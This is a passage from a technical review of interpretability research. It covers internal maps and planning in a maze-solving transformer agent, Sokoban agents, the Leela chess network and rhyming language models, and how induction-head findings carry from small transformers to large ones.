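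A final query token gives only the agent's current state, and the agent must output the best action from there. During training, the network learned to copy the optimal action in many mazes, so despite the method's name, it did not learn from reward by trial and error.

Fang and Rajan trained separate models for two kinds of maze. One was a 5-by-5 grid with the goal in a different square each time. The other was a branching tree with up to 127 places on seven levels and the goal at one of the tips. A list of ten random numbers describes each place, and every maze gets new lists, so the agent can't recognise places from earlier mazes and has to use the context to work out where it is.

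In new grids, the agent performed almost optimally once its context included a single visit to the goal. It did better than a DQN and a table-based Q-learner trained on the same records, although neither had experience of other mazes. When the records showed only a roundabout route, the agent still took the shortest path in over 60% of trials (2% by chance), often through squares that weren't in the records.

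### How the agent's map forms

Fang and Rajan recorded the query token's activations for every place in a maze and plotted them in two dimensions. After one step of context, the points had no spatial order. After 250 steps, the points for neighbouring squares of a grid lay next to each other. In the tree mazes, the main branches separated but the finer layout stayed blurred.

They measured the match using kernel alignment, which is CKA with one network's table of inner products replaced by a table computed from the maze. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the number of moves between two places, the maze's table is

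*K*(*i*, *j*) = γ to the power *D*(*i*, *j*)

With γ = 0.8, a place scores 1 with itself, 0.8 with a neighbour and 0.41 with a place four moves away. Alignment rose as the context grew in both kinds of maze, but was lower in the tree mazes. In the grid mazes, it was highest at layer 2 and hardly changed when the researchers removed the rewards from the records.

The absolute alignment scores are somewhat inflated, because Fang and Rajan used the γ that gave the highest alignment for each kind of maze. They also gave neighbouring places similar descriptions, so the input already contained some of the layout. This similarity can't explain why alignment rises with context, since the descriptions stay the same. When they removed it from the tree mazes, a coarse map still formed, but it was less clear.

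The maps also line up across grids. Fang and Rajan compared the agent's representations of the same square in 100 grids, each with its own descriptions. With little context, the representations of all squares were alike. As the context grew, the representations of the same square in two grids became more similar than those of two different squares. Actions such as "up" have the same code in every grid, so an agent that keeps track of its moves can identify the top-left corner whatever its description. These maps all come from one network, so their agreement doesn't show that a second network would form the same map.

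### From a map to a move

In the grids, Fang and Rajan could decode the agent's coordinates from layer 2 with an error of less than one square, using a probe trained on other grids. They could also decode the angle from the agent to the goal. The agent's choices got worse when they blocked the query's attention to records of places near the agent or the goal, but only at layer 2. They propose that the agent first joins neighbouring steps into a map, then compares its position with the goal's and moves in that direction. This would explain the shortcuts, since an agent can know the direction of the goal without having seen the squares in between. But they didn't change the angle inside the network to see whether the agent turned, so the evidence for this last step is indirect.

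Direction is of no use in a tree maze, so the agent uses a different method there. It goes back towards the root by default, which is nearly always right. Only six of the 127 places, all on the path from the root to the goal, require a left or right turn, and the agent has to recognise them.

It does so by adding information to its tokens for earlier steps. Probes showed that these tokens came to encode whether each step lay on the path to the goal and which action would undo it. At the last layer, the agent chose just as well when the query could attend only to tokens from its current place. Narrowing these to tokens on the path made no difference, but leaving only tokens off the path made its choices worse. The tokens therefore hold the results of earlier computation as well as the original experience.

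The same architecture and training method produced two different mechanisms, so the environment had a large effect on what the network learned. Anyone claiming that language models share "the agent's mechanism" would have to specify which one.

### Tests for values and planning

Standard reinforcement-learning methods either learn values or plan with a model of the environment. Fang and Rajan tested for both. In these mazes, the value of a place is γ raised to the number of moves between it and the goal. They trained one probe to predict this value and another to predict a version based on straight-line distance.

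The two versions differ whenever the goal lies diagonally from the agent. If the goal is two squares up and two across, it is four moves away but 2.8 squares away in a straight line. With γ = 0.8, the value is 0.41 by moves and 0.53 by straight line. The agent can't move diagonally, so the move-based value is the true one, but the probe for the straight-line value was more accurate. Fang and Rajan infer that the agent represents where places are, and that the apparent value signal is a by-product. In the trees, they could decode value reliably only within two or three steps of the goal, which is too short a range to guide the agent from farther away.

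A planner that works out a route when it has to act needs information about the places along the way. Fang and Rajan used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Steps near the agent or the goal mattered, while those in between had little or no influence. Blocking the query's attention to the places in between also left the agent's decisions intact.

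These tests count against planning at the moment of decision, but they don't rule out other possibilities. The integrated-gradients test compared the real records with copies that lacked only the actions, so it would miss anything the agent inferred from the sequence of states. In the tree mazes, the records also seem to link up backwards from the goal before the query arrives, which could reasonably be called planning in advance. Other small agents, such as the Sokoban agent, do form plans.

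The agent was trained only to copy correct moves, so it didn't need to estimate reward. This makes the lack of a value signal less surprising, and the result is weak evidence about agents trained on reward. Fang and Rajan also analysed mainly one model for each kind of maze, the best of ten training runs, so it isn't clear how often training leads to these mechanisms.

### Language models tracing a graph of words

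Park and colleagues placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave the resulting sequence to Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. They also used a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30, and got similar results with four other models from the Llama and Gemma families.

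For each word, they averaged the activations from its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the words formed a grid, though nothing in their ordinary meanings suggested it. To measure this, the researchers used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations *h* of neighbouring words:

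*E* = sum of ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbours *i* and *j*

The energy fell as the context grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

Low energy doesn't guarantee a good map. In the four-state square from earlier, suppose states joined by a side are neighbours. Network A, which represents the whole square, has an energy of 4, while network C, which lost one coordinate, has an energy of 2. Dividing each energy by the total over all pairs gives 0.5 for both networks, so the normalised score doesn't distinguish them either. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) also measured the correlation between distances in the representation and distances in the graph. This correlation is 1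 for A and 0.5 for C.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two strongest directions of the activations kept the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order. A map built from context can therefore exist alongside older knowledge, and a plot of only the two strongest directions would not show it.

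In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues shifted the last word's activation along the three strongest directions to another word's average position. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. On the ring, the figures were 77% and 20%. These directions affect the model's predictions but, according to the paper, don't fully explain them.

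### A simpler explanation

A 2026 blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the map is a by-product of the induction circuit, a much simpler and well-known mechanism in language models. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. It uses two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position of the next one, and induction heads then find what followed earlier appearances of the current word. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so the circuit makes valid predictions without a map.

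Previous-token heads could also produce the map. Each word's representation gets mixed with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, word *i* changes from its original vector *e*ᵢ to

*e*ᵢ + average of *e*ⱼ over the neighbours *j* of *i*

The four-state square shows why this works. Each state starts with a random vector of length 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions. Such vectors are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between any two states is about 2. After mixing, the squared distance is about 1 between neighbours and still about 2 between opposite corners. These are network A's distances, so one round of mixing turns an arrangement with no structure into the square. The post reports the same effect for the 4-by-4 grid.

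The post also tested this account by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which normally reached an accuracy of about 0.90:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid visible in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

Without the induction heads, the model still has the map but performs badly, so the map alone isn't enough for the task. Park and colleagues' intervention is inconclusive, because moving "apple" to the position of "sand" may simply cause an induction head to match it with "sand" and retrieve the words that followed "sand". They rejected memorisation as an explanation because accuracy rose more slowly than it would with perfect recall after one or two sightings. But an induction circuit can recall imperfectly,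 so the slower rise doesn't rule it out.

The simpler account also has a gap, because previous-token heads are active from the beginning of a text but the grid appears only after many words. The post acknowledges this, and also that real attention heads transform what they copy instead of just adding it. Still, the account explains most of the known results with a mechanism that researchers had already found in language models while studying other questions.

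### Whether language models can use the map

Lepori and colleagues tested whether language models can use these maps for anything else. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. When the list of words was part of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid neighbour. When the same list was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens, the models struggled, even though the map was about equally good in both cases.

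In a second task, the models read a walk and then several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it. Accuracy was generally poor, reaching at most about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%. These models could therefore often work out the rule, but not from a map they had built themselves. The map was also fainter in the representations of words in the examples than in those of words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert", meaning that a probe can find them but the model doesn't use them for the new task.

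If the model relied on induction circuits, we would expect these failures. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token, and after a user's message that token is a formatting marker rather than the last word of the walk. A two-step rule also requires pairs of words that never appeared side by side. In the examples, a word no longer follows one of its neighbours, so mixing would not maintain the map there.

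Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The researchers also couldn't examine the models' internals, so they couldn't tell from a correct answer whether the model had used a map in its activations or worked one out in writing.

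### Comparing the two cases

| | Fang and Rajan's agent | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the context contains | States, actions and rewards | Words visited |
| What the network encodes | Places, coordinates and angle to the goal | Which words are neighbours |
| Geometry | Clear in grids, coarse in trees | Grids, rings and honeycombs |
| Training signal | Optimal action | Mainly the next token in ordinary text |
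| Causal evidence | Blocking attention to particular records | Shifting activations, switching off heads |
| Use beyond familiar steps | Shortcuts through unseen squares | Poor on two-step rules |

Researchers have studied the two kinds of network separately but have not tested whether their maps match. Fang and Rajan cite the language-model result as a parallel, and Park and colleagues note that their task resembles those used for in-context reinforcement learning. Neither group ran both kinds of network on the same task or compared their activations directly. There is good evidence that both build a map that improves with context, but the idea that they build it in the same way, or for the same purpose, is inferred from resemblance.

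Neighbour-mixing could explain part of the agent's map too. Each of its tokens contains two neighbouring states, and first-layer attention between tokens mostly links nearby places. But mixing alone can't explain why a probe trained on some grids finds coordinates in others. Because each grid has new random descriptions, mixing alone would encode each map along different directions in activation space, and the probe would fail. The agent must therefore convert each grid into a common set of coordinates. Repeating this test on a language model, with new words for every grid, would show whether it does the same.

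The difference in use probably comes from training. The agent had to output the best action from places all over the maze using only records of random wandering, so it needed to relate distant places to one another. A language model needs only each word's neighbours to continue a random walk. If this explanation is right, a language model that has to reach a goal might build a more useful map than one that only has to predict the next word.

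### What counts as a world model

Researchers often call internal maps like these world models, but the term has no agreed meaning. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition under which a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the world that produced its input. They look at a network's internals because a program could predict a simple game perfectly using only a lookup table. Other researchers use theorems to infer a world model from what an agent can do.

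They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned if no equally simple function could read it from the raw input. It is emergent if no simple function could read it from the output. It is causal if it determines some aspect of what the network does.

The agent's coordinates seem to meet the first two conditions. A probe that sees only a place's random description couldn't locate it in a new grid, and the best action doesn't reveal the agent's exact position. The case for the agent's angle to the goal is weaker, because the best action already gives the rough direction. Llama's word map meets the two conditions less well, because counting which words appear side by side would reveal the graph, and Llama's output gives almost the same information by assigning a high probability to each word's neighbours. Researchers have shown that shifting Llama's activations changes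 its predictions, but they haven't done the equivalent causal test on the agent's coordinates.

### World or statistics

A map inside a network might reflect the world, or only the statistics of the sequences the network learned from. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examined this with random walks that had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. Small transformers predicted the next move from the first few. The researchers varied the walks by adding a second possible endpoint or obstacles.

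Right after the first attention step, the transformers represented the walker's position and the time. The attention head averaged all the moves so far with roughly equal weights, which gives the average displacement. This representation was almost the same for different kinds of walk, with CKA of 0.95–0.97 between the well-trained networks. Later layers converted it into the probabilities of the next move, and similarity dropped, in one pair of variants from 0.82 to 0.43.

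The two explanations coincide here because position and time describe the world and are also exactly the statistics needed to predict the rest of the walk. But the transformers kept more detail than the next move required. With obstacles, three different squares had identical probabilities for the next move, and the networks still represented them differently. The paper's explanation is that attention can compute position with very little computation. Position is also the sum of the moves, so a linear probe could find it in the raw input, and by Li and colleagues' first condition the networks hadn't learned it.

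Sixty recurrent networks trained for the same paper predicted the walks just as well. Probes could find the position in them too, but it was mixed with other information instead of having a separate stage. The difference matters because Fang and Rajan's agent and Llama are both transformers, so some of the similarity between their maps may come from attention and might not extend to the convolutional and recurrent agents that are more common in the literature.

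The rules of a task can also determine the geometry. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Probes at the middle layers could tell perfectly whether a digit was present in each row, column or box, but probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time. Overwriting the row, column and box information changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases. The network had organised the board around the rows, columns and boxes that the rules of Sudoku depend on, rather than cell by cell.

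A transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan shows both influences. An earlier study had concluded that its internal map was incoherent, because a map reconstructed from its moves included many streets that don't exist. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map. They decoded 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. But the model organised its representations mainly by which turns were legal, and only weakly by distance in the city. It made illegal turns when it briefly confused one intersection with another, usually late in a long route and still far from the destination. Poor performance is therefore not good evidence that a network lacks a map, and this also applies to the language models that failed Lepori and colleagues' tests.

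This model also has a counterpart to the agent's angle to the goal. Beckmann and colleagues found a circular representation of the direction to the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they fixed it to one direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The same two interventions would show whether Fang and Rajan's agent steers by its angle. The taxi model differs from a large language model in that it was trained only on routes, and it learned one city in training instead of building a new map from each context.

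## Planning inside game-playing agents and language models

A network can have an accurate map without using it to work out a route. Fang and Rajan's maze transformer, for example, solves its mazes without planning step by step. Other networks seem to plan, and researchers have looked for plans inside agents that play Sokoban and chess and inside language models that write rhyming verse.

### A test for planning

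A large collection of good habits could produce the same moves as planning, so playing well doesn't prove that a network plans, even in a game that rewards foresight. Bush and colleagues therefore define planning by what happens inside the agent. The agent has to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use those evaluations to choose its present action.

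Probes can test whether a network represents actions, and interventions can test whether those representations affect its behaviour. It is harder to establish that the network evaluates its plans, since researchers have to show that it drops or changes a plan because of where the plan would lead.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) propose a related test for language models. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also makes the model choose earlier words that lead up to it. They require both kinds before they call something planning. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it can write "is" next without knowing the answer, so this would be forward planning only.

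### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent is model-free, so its designers gave it no simulator of the game for trying out moves. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. Besides the probe for box pushes, Bush and colleagues trained a probe for the agent's own steps. Across the board, the predictions form connected paths, many of which join boxes to targets.

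As the agent computed, these paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the agent first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they don't show how often it does so.

The evidence that the agent acts on its plans is stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the square where the long route began. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They tried this on 200 levels where the agent had two routes and 200 where a box did, and compared the probe's vectors with random ones:

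| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors made the agent take the long route surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. The box edits at layer 3 are the clearest evidence, since random vectors rarely worked there.

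These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own agent of the same design, with 1.29 million parameters, and tested it on hard levels from a standard collection. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% (F1 penalises both false alarms and misses), and it predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Editing the activations changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate was 82.5%. The corresponding rates for the agent's own steps were only 7.1% and 20.7%, so the plan seems to be mainly about where the boxes will go.

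### Extra thinking time

If the agent builds its plan gradually, more computation should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues tested this by making the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level while it kept processing the same board. Over those steps, its plans became steadily better predictions of its later actions. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when its representations of future moves became clear.

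In the 2024 study, giving the agent six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it would otherwise have pushed its first box about four steps too early. One bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent often walked in circles at the start of a level, although each step slightly reduced its reward. They suspected it was gaining time to plan. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circling. When they replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then made the same moves it had made after circling, for at least 30 steps, in at least 60% of levels.

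### How the agent builds a path

The 2024 study distinguished having a plan from searching for one. An agent that searches generates several plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the one with the highest value. The researchers could not find a value for each plan in their agent's activations and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search. Bush and colleagues, however, had described the agent's method as resembling a search from both ends.

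In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did much to settle this by examining the agent's weights. The agent has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the numbers directly represent future movement. For example, a "right" channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Wiping the memory of the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%.

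The network's convolutional filters, called kernels, build the paths. In a simplified case, a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 5, so the box has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4.

1. Kernels that read the board activate the "right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target.
2. A forward kernel copies this activity one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Squares 2 and 3 become active together, which completes the path.
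3. If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels carry it back to the box, and the path fades.

Other kernels continue a path around a corner. They are weaker than the kernels that continue it straight, so the agent tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. If two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. When they deleted the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

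The agent therefore compares routes without calculating the value of each. Every step reduces the reward, so a longer route has a lower value, but activity in the path channels doesn't fall with length. The agent usually chooses the shorter route because it connects the box and target sooner. The lack of a value calculation may be why the earlier attempt to find a value for each plan failed. The comparison is a limited form of evaluation that removes impossible routes and favours short ones.

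Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kernels and the same competition in four more agents they trained independently. When they strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. Few accounts of a network's mechanism have supported such a specific prediction. However, all five agents have the same architecture and play the same game, and convolution makes it easy to copy activity from one square to the next.

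### Look-ahead in a chess transformer

Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays chess, is closer in design to a language model than the Sokoban agent is. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It is also much larger than the Sokoban agent, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Leela normally guides a search program, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, as it chose a move in a single pass. The network had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version, so search had shaped its training even though it wasn't running a search itself.

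Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. The third move in each puzzle is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. A probe could read the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

To test whether Leela uses this information, the researchers ran it on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. At layer 10, doing this for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the largest drop was 0.55. One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over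 a tenth of the puzzles.

These experiments followed one line of play, so they didn't show whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied positions with two roughly equal lines. Disturbing Leela's activations at the square of one line's third move often made it more likely to begin the other line, which suggests that both influence its choice. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe for the seventh was weak. The same attention head handled several of these steps, but other heads handled different patterns of squares, and the results also depended on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not rule out that all this is sophisticated pattern matching.

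Leela doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to find which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output was wrong. Leela's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the later layers shifted towards safe moves, and most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece.

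When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safety had overridden the solution. The steering probably did more than remove an override, though, because the steered Leela also solved 34.4% of a separate set of puzzles that no layer had got right. Chess puzzles reward aggression, so any steering toward it should help. Even so, a working plan inside a network clearly doesn't guarantee that the network will use it.

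### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's main example, in which the model completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers broke the model's activations into features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

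Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word had therefore affected the words leading up to it, which is backward planning. Having two candidates active at once resembles the competing routes in the Sokoban agent, though suppressing one doesn't reveal what determines which one the model uses.

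*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in the wider test, on a sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But Anthropic found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

### How common planning is in language models

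Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's activations, so they have repeated the test on models with public weights. Ma and Rui (2026) made the largest comparison of positions in *Where's the Plan?*, which covers 14 models from three families. For example, they gave a model a first line ending in "fright", replaced its activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". A model that has stored its rhyme at the newline should respond to a change there, while one that uses the first line only when it generates the rhyme should respond only to a change at that line's last word.

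| Model | New rhyme after changing the last word | New rhyme after changing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models that clearly relied on the newline. Information about the rhyme moved there from the last word at around layer 30, and five attention heads carried most of it. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried from the last word, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, close to the 63% from replacing the newline's entire activation at the best single layer. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

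Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of every family, and the signal grew with model size. But Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B didn't use this information, which probes alone would not have shown. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline may encode only the sound to rhyme with, not a chosen word. Ma and Rui didn't test whether this information influenced the words between the newline and the rhyme.

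Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a much more generous conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They made a steering vector from first lines with two different rhymes. Adding it at the end of a new first line usually changed the rhyme of the second line. But they chose the steering position that worked best, and steering at the last word amounts to changing the ending of the first line. A model that chooses its rhyme only on reaching the end of the second line would respond in the same way.

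Their better evidence concerns the words leading up to the rhyme. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in that word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words did make it more likely. Planning could cause this, but so could a shared topic, since a line about darkness is likely to end in "night" whether or not the model planned it.

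Hanna and Ameisen's study of the Qwen-3 family suggests that the models mostly improvise. It traced how features affect one another as a model finishes a couplet. Near the end of the second line, features for "close to the end of a line" make the model attend to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward in time for the rhyme. Changing the rhyme features in advance produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which normally rhyme about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the study's definition classes this as forward planning without backward planning.

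The same models do plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". When "an" was correct, the 14-billion-parameter version chose it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The model already had features for "accountant" when it chose the article. Deleting them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected the answers of models that had failed. Larger models also showed occasional signs of planning short phrases, such as "in the night".

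Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the newline. Steering the models strongly towards a particular word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't change the rhyme. Replacing the newline's activations at every layer with those from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Injecting a rhyme feature worked only right before the rhyming word, where random features also had their greatest effect. An intervention that works at only one position can therefore show planning only if that position is well before the word it changes.

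Planning in these models increases with size, but not consistently. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline, though it is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest current models, which may plan further ahead.

### What the agents and language models share

The Sokoban agent, Leela and some language models all represent something about the future that affects what they do now. They differ in most other ways that researchers have measured:

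| | Sokoban agent | Leela | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they represent | Whole routes | The next few moves | A word or a rhyme |
| Where | On the squares that boxes and the agent will leave | On the squares where pieces will land | At the end of the previous line, or just before the planned word |
| How far ahead | About 50 steps | Up to 7 moves, weakly | Often one word, sometimes a line |
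| Computation | 3 layers, run 3 times per move, with memory | 15 layers, run once per move | Every layer once per token, with access to earlier tokens |

Attention heads in both Leela and Gemma-3-27B carry information from one position to another. But Gemma's heads copy the sound of a word already on the page, while Leela's carry information about a move that the network had to work out. Copying information between positions is a basic function of attention, so this similarity may reflect the transformer's design more than a shared method of planning.

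An agent doesn't need recurrence to form a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also reported a causal plan representation in a Sokoban agent without it. Recurrence does let the usual, recurrent agent extend its plan by reusing the same kernels, and improve it by waiting. A language model can use more computation by writing out its reasoning, but then much of the plan is in the text rather than only in the activations.

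The tasks may explain part of the difference. A Sokoban agent that doesn't look ahead gets stuck, whereas a language model can usually find a rhyme at the last moment. Training may matter too. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model has just made a mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their mistakes. If so, backward planning should increase when developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model.

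To show a common mechanism, researchers would need to give an agent and a language model the same puzzle, such as a Sokoban level. The language model would read the level as text and solve it without writing out its reasoning. Researchers would look for representations of future pushes in both networks, then block a late part of the planned route and check whether the change travels back, step by step, to the first move. They would also need to identify the components that carry the change. A small transformer trained on reward would help separate the effects of architecture from those of training. None of the studies described here made this comparison, and Jenner and colleagues state that their results on Leela allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

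## How findings from small transformers have fared in large ones

None of the studies of planning followed one mechanism from a small agent into a large language model. The record is better for small transformers. Researchers have worked out in detail how some of them copy text or add numbers, then looked for the same mechanisms in models thousands of times larger. This is an easier test than comparing agents with language models, because the small and large transformers share a basic architecture and sometimes a training objective.

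### Induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in very small transformers, with two layers and no MLPs. The circuit, which may explain how Llama maps a graph of words, copies text in two steps. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", a previous-token head first marks "Dursley" as coming after "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds that mark and makes "Dursley" more likely to come next.

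The search relies on the earlier head's mark, so ordinary one-layer transformers don't develop the circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by letting each attention head mix the label it searches for at each position with the label from the position before, which performs the first step. One-layer models with this change learned from context much better than ordinary ones.

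Olsson and colleagues also made the larger claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They compared this measure with the growth of induction heads during training in 34 transformers of different sizes. In models with more than one layer, both rose abruptly in the same short period, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

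The evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning was weaker for larger models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, removing them also clearly reduced it, but some of the learning could have come from the MLPs. For the largest models, the researchers had no removal experiments and relied mainly on the fact that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. They acknowledged that something else might have caused both changes, such as the model learning to pass information between layers.

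*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) later confirmed that the heads are common, finding them in all eight small open models it examined. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a test of the search step, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But removing the whole MLP in the same layer harmed copying at least as much as removing the head, so copying doesn't depend on the heads alone.

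The claim about in-context learning has held up less well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a summary of the task, such as "name the capital of this country". Adding its average output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model do the task.

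The researchers gave each model ten worked examples and a new question. Induction heads and function-vector heads score somewhat alike on tests for either role, so the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. The gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

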